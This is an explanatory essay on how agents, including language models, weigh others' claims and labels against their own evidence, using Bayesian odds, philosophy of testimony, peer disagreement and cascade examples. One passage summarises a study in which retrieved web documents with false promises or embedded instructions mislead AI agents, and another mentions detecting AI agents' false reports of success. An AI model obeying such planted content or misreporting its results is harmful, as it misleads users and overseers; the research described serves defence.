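# Learning from claims and labels that conflict with an agent's own experience

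## Claims, labels and observations: the problem and its terms

A learning agent, whether a person, a robot or a language model, gets information from its own observations and experiments, and from the answers, ratings, advice, documents and instructions that others supply. Sometimes these two sources disagree. The agent then has to decide how far to believe the claim, how far to believe its own results, and what the disagreement implies about whoever made the claim. Philosophers study this problem under the name of testimony, while computer scientists study it under several names, including label noise, learning from advice and data poisoning.

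Suppose an agent that maintains the pipework in a plant tests a line, measures no flow and concludes that the line's valve is shut. A technician tells it that the valve is open. The agent's flow sensor may have failed. The technician may have misread the handle, or may be lying to cover up a job they didn't do. Or the technician may mean another valve, in which case both are right and there is no conflict. From the disagreement alone, the agent can't tell which explanation is right, but each calls for a different next step: testing the sensor, asking the technician to look again, no longer relying on the technician, or asking which valve they meant.

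Always trusting the instruments does not solve the problem. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The staff did not know that cooling water was escaping and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. The lamp they relied on had worked as built. It went out when the electric power that opened the valve went off, and no instrument showed the valve's actual position. The operators correctly observed that the lamp was out but wrongly inferred that the valve had shut. They made a similar mistake about the core because they had no gauge for the water around it and took a high water level in a neighbouring tank as a sign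 that the core was covered.

### Assertion, source, own experience, ground truth

An *assertion* is anything a source supplies as true or good, such as a statement, label, rating, piece of advice or document. The *source* is the person or thing that supplies it, such as the technician, a paid labeller, a website or another program. *Own experience* is what the learner has without relying on the source it is judging: observations, rewards, test results or, for a trained model, knowledge it already holds. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, even if no one in the process can see it. In the plant, it is the valve's actual position.

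In a simulation, experimenters can keep ground truth separate from belief. One experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) fed a scripted falsehood to five artificial actors. The wording was always identical, and whether the actors believed it depended on how much trust in the source the experimenters had declared. With trust set at +0.6, all five actors believed it on every run, and in each of three runs they made between 837 and 961 attempts to act on it. The simulation rejected every attempt because it kept its own record of what existed. Few learners outside a laboratory have their actions checked against such a record, so a false belief can last as long as nothing tests it.

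A learner that does not track its sources has little basis for choosing between conflicting claims. In an example from *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a friend tells Sam to disregard a label, and Sam then reads the label, which contradicts the friend. Sam believes the friend, who is more credible. The order of the messages does not matter here, though it would if Sam trusted both about equally. A system that does not represent credibility may instead believe whichever message came last or stood out most. *ATOBench* (2026) recommends that AI agents probing computer systems for security holes keep a ledger of important beliefs, recording each one's source, the level of confidence in it, and whether anything has verified or contradicted it.

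The definition of assertion is deliberately wide so that it includes acts other than uttering a sentence, such as a crowd worker clicking "cat" under a photograph or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, covers both. On her account, an act of communication is testimony for the hearer if the hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended. The click then means "this picture shows a cat". The thumbs-up means something like "this answer was good", though it might equally mean "I enjoyed this answer", and this ambiguity causes considerable trouble in practice.

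Software that reads web pages has not always treated their contents as assertions. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two messages that a ticket-buying agent might find. One offers a fare of £100 and tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other offers the same fare and promises to refund 90% of it after three days. Defences that search for hidden commands can catch the first message, but the second contains only information, which is harmful if the promise is a lie. In a test with 60 invented cases, Schlichtkrull asked 19 language models whether a retrieved document should go into a summary for a user. Without help, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the malicious documents. For every model, a fact-check of the claim lowered this rate and a warning about the source lowered it further. The test used 2025 systems and supplied the fact-checks, so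 the results are better evidence that knowledge of the source matters than of how current agents would perform alone.

An instruction is neither true nor false, but it carries information about what somebody wants, and that information can be wrong. A supervisor who says "close valve 4" while thinking of valve 5 has misinformed the agent about what the supervisor wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, similarly says that models should go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand the intentions behind them. An instruction inside a quoted document or a tool's output may not have come from anyone with authority. An earlier version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, says that such text "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow".

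### How models learn, and where assertions come in

In *supervised learning*, the learner sees examples paired with labels, such as photographs with the names of animals. It guesses the label, compares its guess with the one given, and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the next guess closer. Each label is an assertion, but the basic procedure treats every label as ground truth, so a wrong one pushes the learner towards a wrong answer. The learner has little experience of its own to check a label against, apart from the patterns it has found in the other labels.

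*Reinforcement learning* replaces the label with a reward. The agent acts, the situation changes, a number arrives, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward over time. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the standard form of one common method, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much future reward follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

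$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent learns, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets the weight given to later rewards. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. Because the best value at $s'$ feeds into the value at $s$, a reward at the end of a long sequence gradually raises the value of the steps that led to it.

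If $r$ comes from the environment, no one is asserting anything. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The proving system accepts or rejects each proof without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

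A language model is trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict each next piece of an enormous amount of text from what came before. Because it is trained to predict what people write, including the false things, it learns common errors as well as common truths. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Much of this is supervised learning, and the chosen answers are the labels.

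In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, raters look at two outputs from a language model and say which is better. Each such judgment is a *preference label*. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on these labels until it can score new outputs roughly as the raters would. They then run reinforcement learning on the language model with the scores as its reward. The language model thus receives a prediction of an assertion in place of $r$. Silver and Sutton object that the raters judge an output before anyone has seen its consequences, which they call prejudgement, and that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer rewards that measure effects, such as exam results for a tutoring system or resting heart rate for a health assistant.

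### Where observation ends

Assertions are hard to separate from an agent's own experience when a person supplies the reward. Najar and Chetouani describe two ways in which designers have treated this feedback. Some add it to the environment's reward, so that $R' = R + R^h$, where $R^h$ is the number the person supplied. The learner then credits earlier actions for it, as it would for any other reward. Other designers treat the number as a measure of the last action's worth and set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, so that it doesn't affect the values of earlier actions. Neither method checks whether the person was right. An early framework for advice-taking machines, from around 1980, had a separate final step for judging the value of the advice, but Najar and Chetouani note that later systems often merge that step with the ones before it.

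A button press is best treated as both an observation that a number arrived and an assertion that the action deserved it. A learner that simply sums $R$ and $R^h$ can no longer tell the two apart. Some systems, such as TAMER, avoid this by learning a separate function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts what the person would award. A designer can then add this prediction to the environment's reward with a weight $\beta$ that shrinks over time: $R' = R + \beta\hat{H}$. The person's opinion guides early learning and fades as the agent's own results build up, but it fades on a schedule, regardless of how often the person turned out to be right.

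Silver and Sutton would class some human reports as experience. A person who has eaten a cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who judges the recipe is only predicting one. This makes the eater a much better source on the taste, but the report is still not an observation of it, because a polite guest may praise a cake they disliked. Silver and Sutton also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and much of its experience is of people.

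Now suppose the technician can recalibrate the flow sensor. A reading from it is still good evidence against a stranger's claim about the valve, but much weaker evidence against the technician's, because the technician may have influenced both the claim and the reading. So the same reading can count as the agent's own experience when the agent judges one source but not when it judges another. *ATOBench* states a strict rule for agents whose target may be feeding them false evidence: "Raw HTTP responses are observations, not facts" (an HTTP response is what a web server sends back). The agent has observed that the server sent a certain message, but any information in the message about the server is still an assertion by the server's owner, to be held at low confidence until concrete behaviour supports it.

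The hardest case is knowledge that a model took from other people's text. A pretrained model can state the boiling point of water but has never measured it. Philosophers called reductionists say that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. A pretrained model has almost no reasons of that kind. People might not do much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection to reductionism that someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, must either return to Alice or go on forever, and that nobody has time to confirm all of history and medicine in person.

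The definition of own experience given above requires only independence from the source under judgment. What a model learned from thousands of writers can count against a single new web page if those writers are unconnected, but not if they all copied the page or drew on documents that the page's owner planted. Independent writers can also agree and still be wrong. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Only contact with the world, through experiments and their results, could have corrected it.

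### Why a false assertion is false

*Chance* errors, such as a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention, tend to cancel out, so the usual remedy is to ask several people and combine their answers.

*Systematic bias* does not cancel out as the agent collects more opinions. If every technician in the plant learned from the same outdated diagram, a tenth opinion only makes the agent surer of the wrong answer. The agent needs a *trusted check*, a small amount of evidence that does not come from the technicians, to measure the direction and size of their bias.

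With *deliberate falsehood*, the source chooses the error. It may know how the agent checks claims, and it can tell the truth on many small matters so that the agent believes one large lie. The remedy is to rely on evidence that the source cannot influence. Recognising that a falsehood was deliberate is a separate problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that compares an AI agent's final report of success with an independent re-grading of the run. The paper calls a contradiction a "lie" for convenience, but acknowledges that the comparison shows only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it was. Schlichtkrull argues that wording is also a poor guide, because true and false claims generally look alike on the surface.

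A statement can also be true even when the speaker means to deceive. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sanford Goldberg, the normally reliable Fred invents a story for Wilma about where Barney has been all day, and by luck the story is true. A learner that scored Fred by whether his claims were true would count the story in his favour. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a listener's decisions while every disclosed fact remains true, so checking each statement would reveal nothing wrong.

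The last cause is that the source *answered a different question*. For example, the technician meant another valve, or the rater scored politeness when the developer wanted accuracy. Such an assertion is false only as an answer to the question the learner had in mind, so discarding it or trusting the source less wastes good information. The learner has to find out which question the source was answering, and it can ask if the source is present, as the technician is.

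## How far a claim should change a belief

Suppose the agent has asked, and the technician did mean the same valve. The two now really disagree, and probability theory has a rule for how much less sure the agent should be that the valve is shut.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the valve is open and $E$ the event that the technician says "open". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $H$ once the agent has heard the report:

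$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The same formula holds for $\neg H$, the hypothesis that the valve is shut. Dividing the formula for $H$ by the formula for $\neg H$ removes $P(E)$, which is often hard to estimate, and leaves

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely a source is to make the assertion if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

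Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.9 that a valve is shut, which is odds of 9 to 1. A technician who is right 80% of the time, whichever way the valve is set, says it is open. The technician would say this with probability 0.8 if the valve were open and 0.2 if it were shut, so the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of "open". The odds on "shut" drop from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, and the probability drops to 9/13, or about 0.69. If a second, equally reliable technician inspects the valve separately and also says "open", the odds become 9 to 16 and the probability of "shut" falls to 0.36. But if the second technician only repeats the first one's report, they would say "open" whether the valve was open or shut, so the likelihood ratio for the second report is 1 and the probability stays at 0.69.

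The rule doesn't give evidence extra weight for coming from the agent's own tests. If those tests have left the agent 90% confident, and a technician who is right 90% of the time contradicts it, the odds are 9 to 9 and the agent should be undecided. A fixed policy such as "always believe the sensor" doesn't use these probabilities, and if the agent's probabilities are accurate, the policy can't do better on average than the calculation.

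The likelihood ratio depends on how often a source makes a claim when it is true and how often it makes the same claim when it is false. Knowing how often the source is right overall is not always enough to work this out. Suppose 80% of the valves in a plant are open, and a technician reports every valve as open without looking. The technician is right 80% of the time, but the likelihood ratio is 1 because the report is the same whether a valve is open or closed.

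This also explains why people rightly believe some very improbable reports. A newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. That number had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, much lower than the paper's misprint rate of 1 in 100. But a misprint could produce any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so if another number had won, the chance of the paper printing this one would be only 0.01/9,999. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to a million, and the odds are 99 to 1 that the paper is right. The odds would be lower if the editor held that ticket, because false reports would then favour that number.

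### Updating on the claim and the source together

So far the agent has known how reliable the technician is. Usually it has to work that out too, and a surprising claim is evidence on both questions. Suppose the technician is either honest, with probability 0.7, and right 95% of the time, or a liar, and wrong 95% of the time. The technician says "open". Four combinations could have led to that report:

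| | Valve open | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0665 | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0315 |
| Liar | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0015 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.2565 |

The four numbers add up to 0.356. The "shut" column makes up 0.288 of that, so the agent's belief that the valve is shut falls 9 points, from 0.90 to about 0.81. The "honest" row makes up 0.098, so its trust in the technician falls 42 points, from 0.70 to about 0.28. In this model, trust falls after any claim that the agent thought more likely false than true.

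The loss of trust carries over to other subjects. If the technician next says that a pump is running, and the agent has no view on the pump, the chance that the technician is right is about 0.30, so the agent should lean towards thinking the pump is off. This odd result depends on assuming that a bad technician lies so consistently that the agent can reverse whatever they say. If bad technicians guess at random instead, the original report moves the probability of "shut" to 0.67 and trust to 0.40, and later claims keep some positive weight. The right update therefore depends on how bad sources behave as well as how common they are, and the agent has to estimate both.

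All of this is sound if the 0.9 is well founded. But suppose the valve is open and the flow sensor has jammed at zero. Every test of the line shows no flow, and an agent that counts each reading as new evidence may raise its belief that the valve is closed to 0.99, although the readings after the first add no information. When an honest technician then says "open", the belief drops only to 0.98, while trust in the technician falls from 0.70 to 0.13. The agent now distrusts a source that could have corrected it, and it will treat later true statements as further evidence that the technician is unreliable. A learner that is confidently wrong will lose trust in every honest source this way, and will lose the most trust where it is most confident.

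Repeated reports from the same source hardly help. If the agent starts out 0.9 sure that the valve is shut, and the same technician inspects it again and again and reports "open" every time, the possibilities narrow to two. Either the technician is honest and the valve is open, with a prior weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or the technician is a liar and the valve is shut, with a prior weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The agent's belief in "shut" therefore never falls below 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, however many reports it receives. One "open" report from each of three technicians, each with a separate 0.7 chance of being honest, would lower it to 0.48. A trusted check does more than either. If someone opens up the pipe after the first report and finds the valve open, trust in the technician rises from 0.28 to 0.98, and if they find it shut, trust drops to 0.11.

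### Whether trust has to be earned

The starting figure of 0.7 is an assumption. An agent that has never dealt with a technician must start with some level of trust, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what could justify that trust.

In *Of Miracles*, a chapter from 1748, the philosopher David Hume argued that only experience can justify believing a report. His premise is that nobody can discover a connection between two things just by thinking about them. People infer one thing from another because they have regularly found the two together. The same is true of a report and the event it describes, whose connection "seems, in itself, as little necessary as any other". The only reason to believe reports is therefore that people have observed that they usually match the facts, and trust should be only as strong as that record. Trust should also be weaker where experience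 has linked something about the testimony to error, and Hume's examples are witnesses who contradict one another, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

Hume also counted an event's improbability against the report of it. He concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. In terms of odds, a report makes a claim more likely than not only if the report's likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the claim. Hume's own arithmetic was cruder. He told readers to subtract the smaller number of experiences from the larger, which, taken literally, treats 100 cases against 50 the same as 50 against none.

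Hume accepted the awkward consequence that an Indian prince who knew nothing of freezing weather "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first accounts of frost, even though he was wrong. The prince was in a similar position to the agent with the jammed sensor. His experience was uniform because it all came from one climate, and he could have learned this only from very strong testimony.

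A few checks can support a great deal of testimony, which partly answers the objection the philosopher C. A. J. Coady made to Hume in 1992, that nobody has time to check enough testimony in person. Suppose a learner thinks a source is equally likely to be honest or a liar, the same two possibilities as before, and has no opinion on anything the source talks about. The source makes a hundred statements. None of them changes the learner's confidence in any single claim, because each is as likely to come from a liar as from an honest source. Then the learner checks one statement and finds it true. Trust in the source rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and confidence in each of the other 99 statements immediately rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. This assumes that a source who is reliable on what the learner checked is also reliable on the rest.

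That condition often doesn't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Elizabeth Fricker the objection that testimony is not uniform, since friends are good sources on the music they like but may be poor ones on politics. Instead of Hume's general record, she and other *local reductionists* require only that the hearer have reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. But a three-year-old seems entitled to believe a parent without any such reasons, and a traveller seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel with very few.

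Thomas Reid, in *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), reversed Hume's order. Reid held that God gave people an instinct to speak the truth and a matching instinct to believe others, and that experience only restrains this belief. His main evidence was that children believe nearly everything and learn caution later. If trust came from reasoning and experience, children would have the least of it and the wisest adults the most. He added that hearers who began evenly balanced between belief and disbelief would accept almost nothing, since most people could not find reasons for a thousandth part of what they hear, and that children in that state would be unteachable. The learner with trust of 0.5 supports his argument, because a hundred statements taught it nothing about the world until its first check, and a small child can check very little.

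Explaining how people come to trust testimony does not settle whether they are right to. To justify trust, Reid relied on the instinct for truthfulness, and Hume agreed that people commonly incline to the truth. They disagreed about whether a hearer must discover this before relying on it. Coady held that the hearer need not. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* summarises his position as the view that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception and memory. The argument from that comparison is that people may rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable, since any proof would have to use them. Testimony is in the same position, since checking Alice's word usually means relying on Bill's, so a hearer may believe what people say until there is a reason to doubt it.

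Critics reply that this permits gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from Jennifer Lackey in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but also has no idea whether aliens write fiction, tell jokes or use English words in the same sense. A post by an unknown blogger raises the same worry. Reid's account suggests a limit to the presumption of trust. He thought people tell the truth by instinct when nothing tempts them to lie. That fits a parent naming animals much better than an anonymous web page, which anyone could have written for any purpose.

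Some philosophers take a middle position on whether a hearer needs reasons to believe a speaker. Fricker requires reasons of adults but not of young children. Another hybrid view requires only weak reasons, enough that belief is not irrational, but also requires that the speaker actually be reliable. This second condition doesn't help a hearer decide whether to believe the speaker, because the hearer can't see whether it holds.

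In practice, the disagreement is about how much to trust a new source at the start. If the agent's trust in the technician is 0.5, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent's probability for "shut" stays at 0.9. If the trust is 0.9, the ratio is about 6 and the probability falls to 0.59. The starting trust matters less as the source builds a record of successes and failures.

### When the other party has the same evidence

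The technician had looked at a handle that the agent couldn't see. Sometimes a source knows less than the learner but is better at drawing conclusions, and then the two can be separated. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give on learning about the seeding. If $P'$ is the forecaster's probability function and $X$ is what the listener knows in addition, the rule is

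$$P(H \mid \text{forecaster has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

Elga calls an adviser treated this way a *guru*. He thinks real gurus are rare, since people would stop deferring to even a trusted forecaster if she predicted that it would rain eggplants.

Deciding how far to change a belief is harder when the other person has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. Philosophers call such a person an *epistemic peer*. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the standard example. Five people agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. One diner calculates in their head that each share is $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed each was right equally often. Neither is tired or tipsy tonight, and neither feels surer than usual. Christensen concludes that the diner should now give the two answers roughly equal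 credence.

Elga defends this as a general principle, the *equal weight view*. Suppose the diner could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever the two disagree. After many disagreements, without anyone checking a bill, the diner would become almost certain of having the better record, and therefore of being better at arithmetic. But comparing answers with a friend gives no evidence about which of them made the mistakes, so the 70% confidence was unreasonable from the start. The agent with the jammed sensor reasoned the same way when it concluded, from its own conviction alone, that the technician was a liar.

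Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence that the two people were judging. Suppose the evidence makes a hypothesis unlikely, and one person correctly gives it a probability of 0.2 while a peer carelessly gives it 0.8. Splitting the difference moves both to 0.5, regardless of which of them judged the evidence correctly. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but the two people misread it as 0.7 and 0.9. The equal weight view implies that they become reasonable by settling on 0.8. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what they should believe depends on both the original evidence and how each of them responded to it.

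Kelly thinks that even a person who is right should give some weight to other people's disagreement. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a well-known conjecture and shows it to several colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the colleagues are wrong, because nobody can be certain they have made no mistake. But a sound proof is very strong evidence, so one colleague's rejection should not reduce the mathematician's confidence to 50%.

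He also answers Elga's argument about the long series. The total evidence view does not justify 70% confidence in every disagreement, because the evidence will sometimes favour the friend. He thinks Elga's principle makes it too hard to change one's mind about a peer. Someone in a seminar may seem sensible in the first week and then, week after week, defend positions with flimsy arguments. It can be reasonable to stop counting that person as a peer on the basis of those disputes alone.

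Kelly concedes the weakness in his position. A dogmatist finds other people's good replies weak, and may feel just as a fair judge does when replies really are weak. In the restaurant bill case, the total evidence view implies that the diner who did the sum correctly should keep their confidence somewhat above one half, but neither diner can tell who that is without redoing the sum.

Both views have to handle cases in which the friend's answer is absurd. In Elga's version, the diner calculates $28 and the friend calculates $280. In Kelly's, the figures are $43 and $450, and $450 is more than the whole bill. Both philosophers agree that the diner can more or less dismiss the friend's figure, but this seems at first to be incompatible with equal weight. Elga replies that the relevant probability is conditional on the circumstances. Before doing any arithmetic, the diner would have said that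 if the friend's answer looked insane, the friend would probably be the one who was wrong. If the friend finds $28 just as insane, and each of them was right in half of their past disputes of that kind, the diner should go back to a 50% probability of being right.

Kelly's simpler explanation is that the diner knows the total, and one person's share can't be more than that. It also works better when the friend is indignant, because the bill rules out $450 however strongly the friend objects to $43. Elga could perhaps treat the comparison with the total as a check independent of the disputed sum, but then the diner's reason for rejecting $450 would come largely from the evidence of the bill, as Kelly says it should.

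Elga points out that if the diner could include everything learned, down to each step of the calculation, among the "circumstances", the equal weight view would amount to no more than ordinary Bayesian updating, so he excludes the disputed reasoning. The dispute is therefore about whether a person's reasoning can count as evidence that the same reasoning was sound. Elga's restriction is the safer policy for a learner that can't verify its own reasoning. The agent's 0.9 should reflect how often its tests have been right in conditions like these, and strong conviction should not raise it. When the learner does have something reliable to check against, such as the total on a bill, Kelly is right that ignoring it wastes information.

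Neither view is the same as averaging, although examples with two numbers can make it look that way. If two forecasters start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.9 from separate evidence, the average is 0.9, but multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or about 0.99. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) discusses how hard it is to state the equal weight view precisely in Bayesian terms.

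Critics also say that equal weight would force people to suspend judgment on every controversial subject. Elga answers that people seldom count their opponents as peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and they have already disagreed about souls, about rights and about withholding treatment from dying infants. Setting aside her reasoning about abortion itself, Ann still thinks that Beth usually gets such questions wrong, so she doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight. If she thinks Beth's record is bad enough, Beth's disagreement should even make her more confident. This reply avoids scepticism, but it relies on the same calculation that led the agent to believe the opposite of what the technician said about the pump. If Ann is the one who is wrong about souls and rights, the calculation will keep her wrong about abortion too.

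### Why the number of voices can mislead

Reid thought that testimony becomes almost irresistible when many witnesses agree, have nothing at stake and could not have arranged their story. If they could have arranged it, the number of witnesses matters much less. Kelly repeats the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, those that hold by meaning alone and those that depend on the world), while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Each student who follows a teacher adds nothing to the evidence that the teacher's opinion already gave. Agreement can also add nothing when people have had no contact. Kelly credits Hartry Field with the point that if two people are sure to respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one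 piece of evidence.

Copying can also start among people who all reason correctly, as two papers from 1992 showed, one by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch and the other by Abhijit Banerjee. In an *information cascade*, people act one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. After a while, everyone sensibly ignores their own information.

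Suppose technicians inspect a valve one after another, and the valve is equally likely to be open or shut. Each takes a private reading that is right 80% of the time, then announces whichever position seems more probable, going by the reading if the odds are even. The valve is shut, but the first two technicians misread it.

| Technician | Private reading | Odds on "open" from earlier announcements | Odds after own reading | Announcement |
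|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | open |
| 2 | open | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | open |
| 3 | shut | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | open |
| 4 | shut | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | open |
| 5 | shut | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | open |

Technician 3 has a correct reading but is right, given the odds, to go against it. Technician 4 realises that technician 3 would have said "open" with either reading, so that announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 16 to 1. Every later technician is in the same position. All five announce "open", even though their five readings combined would favour "shut" by 4 to 1.

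The first two technicians both misread with probability 0.04 and both read correctly with probability 0.64. If their readings differ, their announcements cancel and the next pair starts afresh. The line therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. That is better than one technician's 20% error rate, but a majority vote of a hundred separate readings would be wrong less than once in a billion times.

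An agent listening from outside, which still gives "shut" a probability of 0.9, should treat a hundred announcements of "open" from such a line as two reports and lower that probability only to 0.36. It would do better to ask the technicians for their readings, or to ask each one before they hear from the others. Cascades are also easy to break. If a later technician has a gauge that is right 95% of the time, a reading of "shut" counts 19 to 1 for "shut", just outweighing the 16 to 1 for "open" behind the consensus.

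An experiment on language models shows how much may depend on an unstated assumption of independence. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 yes-or-no questions and told them how up to nine friends, experts or other language models had answered. The group was always unanimous, and the experimenters randomly made it right about half the time. On questions about a passage they were given, the models got 10% to 12% wrong on their own. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, against 16.0% for nine other language models. The researchers could measure the change in odds for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Nine mistaken experts shifted its log-odds by 7.97 on average, a likelihood ratio of nearly 2,900. Nine independent experts, each right about 71% of the time, would justify a shift of that size, so the model's response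 was not absurd given what it had been told. But the prompt did not say whether the experts had consulted one another. If they had answered in turn, as the technicians did, and only two of the nine opinions carried any information, they would have justified a ratio of about 6.

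## Learning whom to trust from one's own results

The language models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment got no feedback on whether the nine experts were right. A learner that acts on a claim usually finds out, at least roughly, whether the claim was right, because the action succeeds or fails. With enough results, it should be able to tell good advisers from bad ones by itself. People are surprisingly slow at this, and psychologists disagree about why.

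### People with a false tip

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose repeatedly between symbols that rewarded them with different probabilities. Before the task, they falsely told participants that a particular symbol was the most likely, or the least likely, to give a reward. Participants kept following this tip even though the rewards they received contradicted it.

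*The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018) reports a later version that shows how long this can last. Participants saw six symbols in three fixed pairs, and one symbol in each pair was correct more often than its partner. The instructions said that the worse symbol of one pair had "the best chance of being correct". A second pair had the same odds but no tip. Participants completed 240 trials, 80 for each pair, and got feedback after every choice.

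The analysis covered the 103 people who had learned the other pairs well enough. By the researchers' fitted model, a typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time in the pair without a tip and about 43% in the pair with one. People improved from each block of trials to the next, but over the whole of training they still did worse than chance. Afterwards the experimenters offered the falsely praised symbol against another that had paid off just as rarely, and people preferred the praised one by odds of almost 5 to 1. Everyone received $20 whatever their score, so following the tip did not reduce their pay.

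Michael Frank, who worked on the original experiment, suggested in a report by Brown University (2011) that the bias may be a by-product of an efficient way to learn. For example, it is better to trust a "Danger: high voltage" sign than to test it by trial and error. But this doesn't explain why people keep believing a tip after their own results contradict it.

Learners might simply start with a strong prior, which delays learning but doesn't stop it. Suppose a learner treats a tip favoring a symbol as equal to having seen the symbol win 20 times in a row, and the symbol really wins 30% of the time. After 50 trials of its own, the learner has on average 35 wins out of 70, counting the 20 from the tip. With more trials, its estimate tends to fall below one half.

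Biased learning can stop it altogether. The model that Doll and colleagues found to fit best is a form of Q-learning in which people exaggerate outcomes that agree with the tip and play down those that don't. Suppose the learner multiplies its correction after a win by $b$ and divides its correction after a loss by $b$. If the symbol wins with probability $p$, the estimate stops moving, on average, when the two corrections balance:

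$$p\,b\,(1-Q) = \frac{(1-p)\,Q}{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = \frac{p\,b^2}{p\,b^2 + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $b = 2$, the learner's estimate settles at 0.63, more than twice the symbol's true win rate, and more trials won't correct it. Because the tip has shaped this estimate, the learner also can't treat it as its own experience when judging the tip.

Tardiff and colleagues compared this model with one in which people must be fairly sure that the symbol pays off less than half the time before they drop it, and with a new one in which they learn its value correctly but add a fixed bonus to it when choosing. The model with the bonus fitted their data best. The two teams therefore disagree about whether the bias is in learning or only in choosing, and *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, a later brain-imaging study,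 still describes the proposals as conflicting. If the bias is in learning, people who discover that a tip was false would have to collect the evidence again, whereas if it is only in choosing, they could use what they had already learned.

A false belief can also survive without any bias in how people process outcomes. *The road not taken* examines the tendency to choose whatever currently seems best, which skews the evidence a person collects. Someone who avoids an option after hearing that it is the worst gets few results that could show otherwise. *Communicated beliefs about action-outcomes* (2018) links the survival of false beliefs to early outcomes that happened to confirm them, and reports that these beliefs can last even when people have no motive to uphold them.

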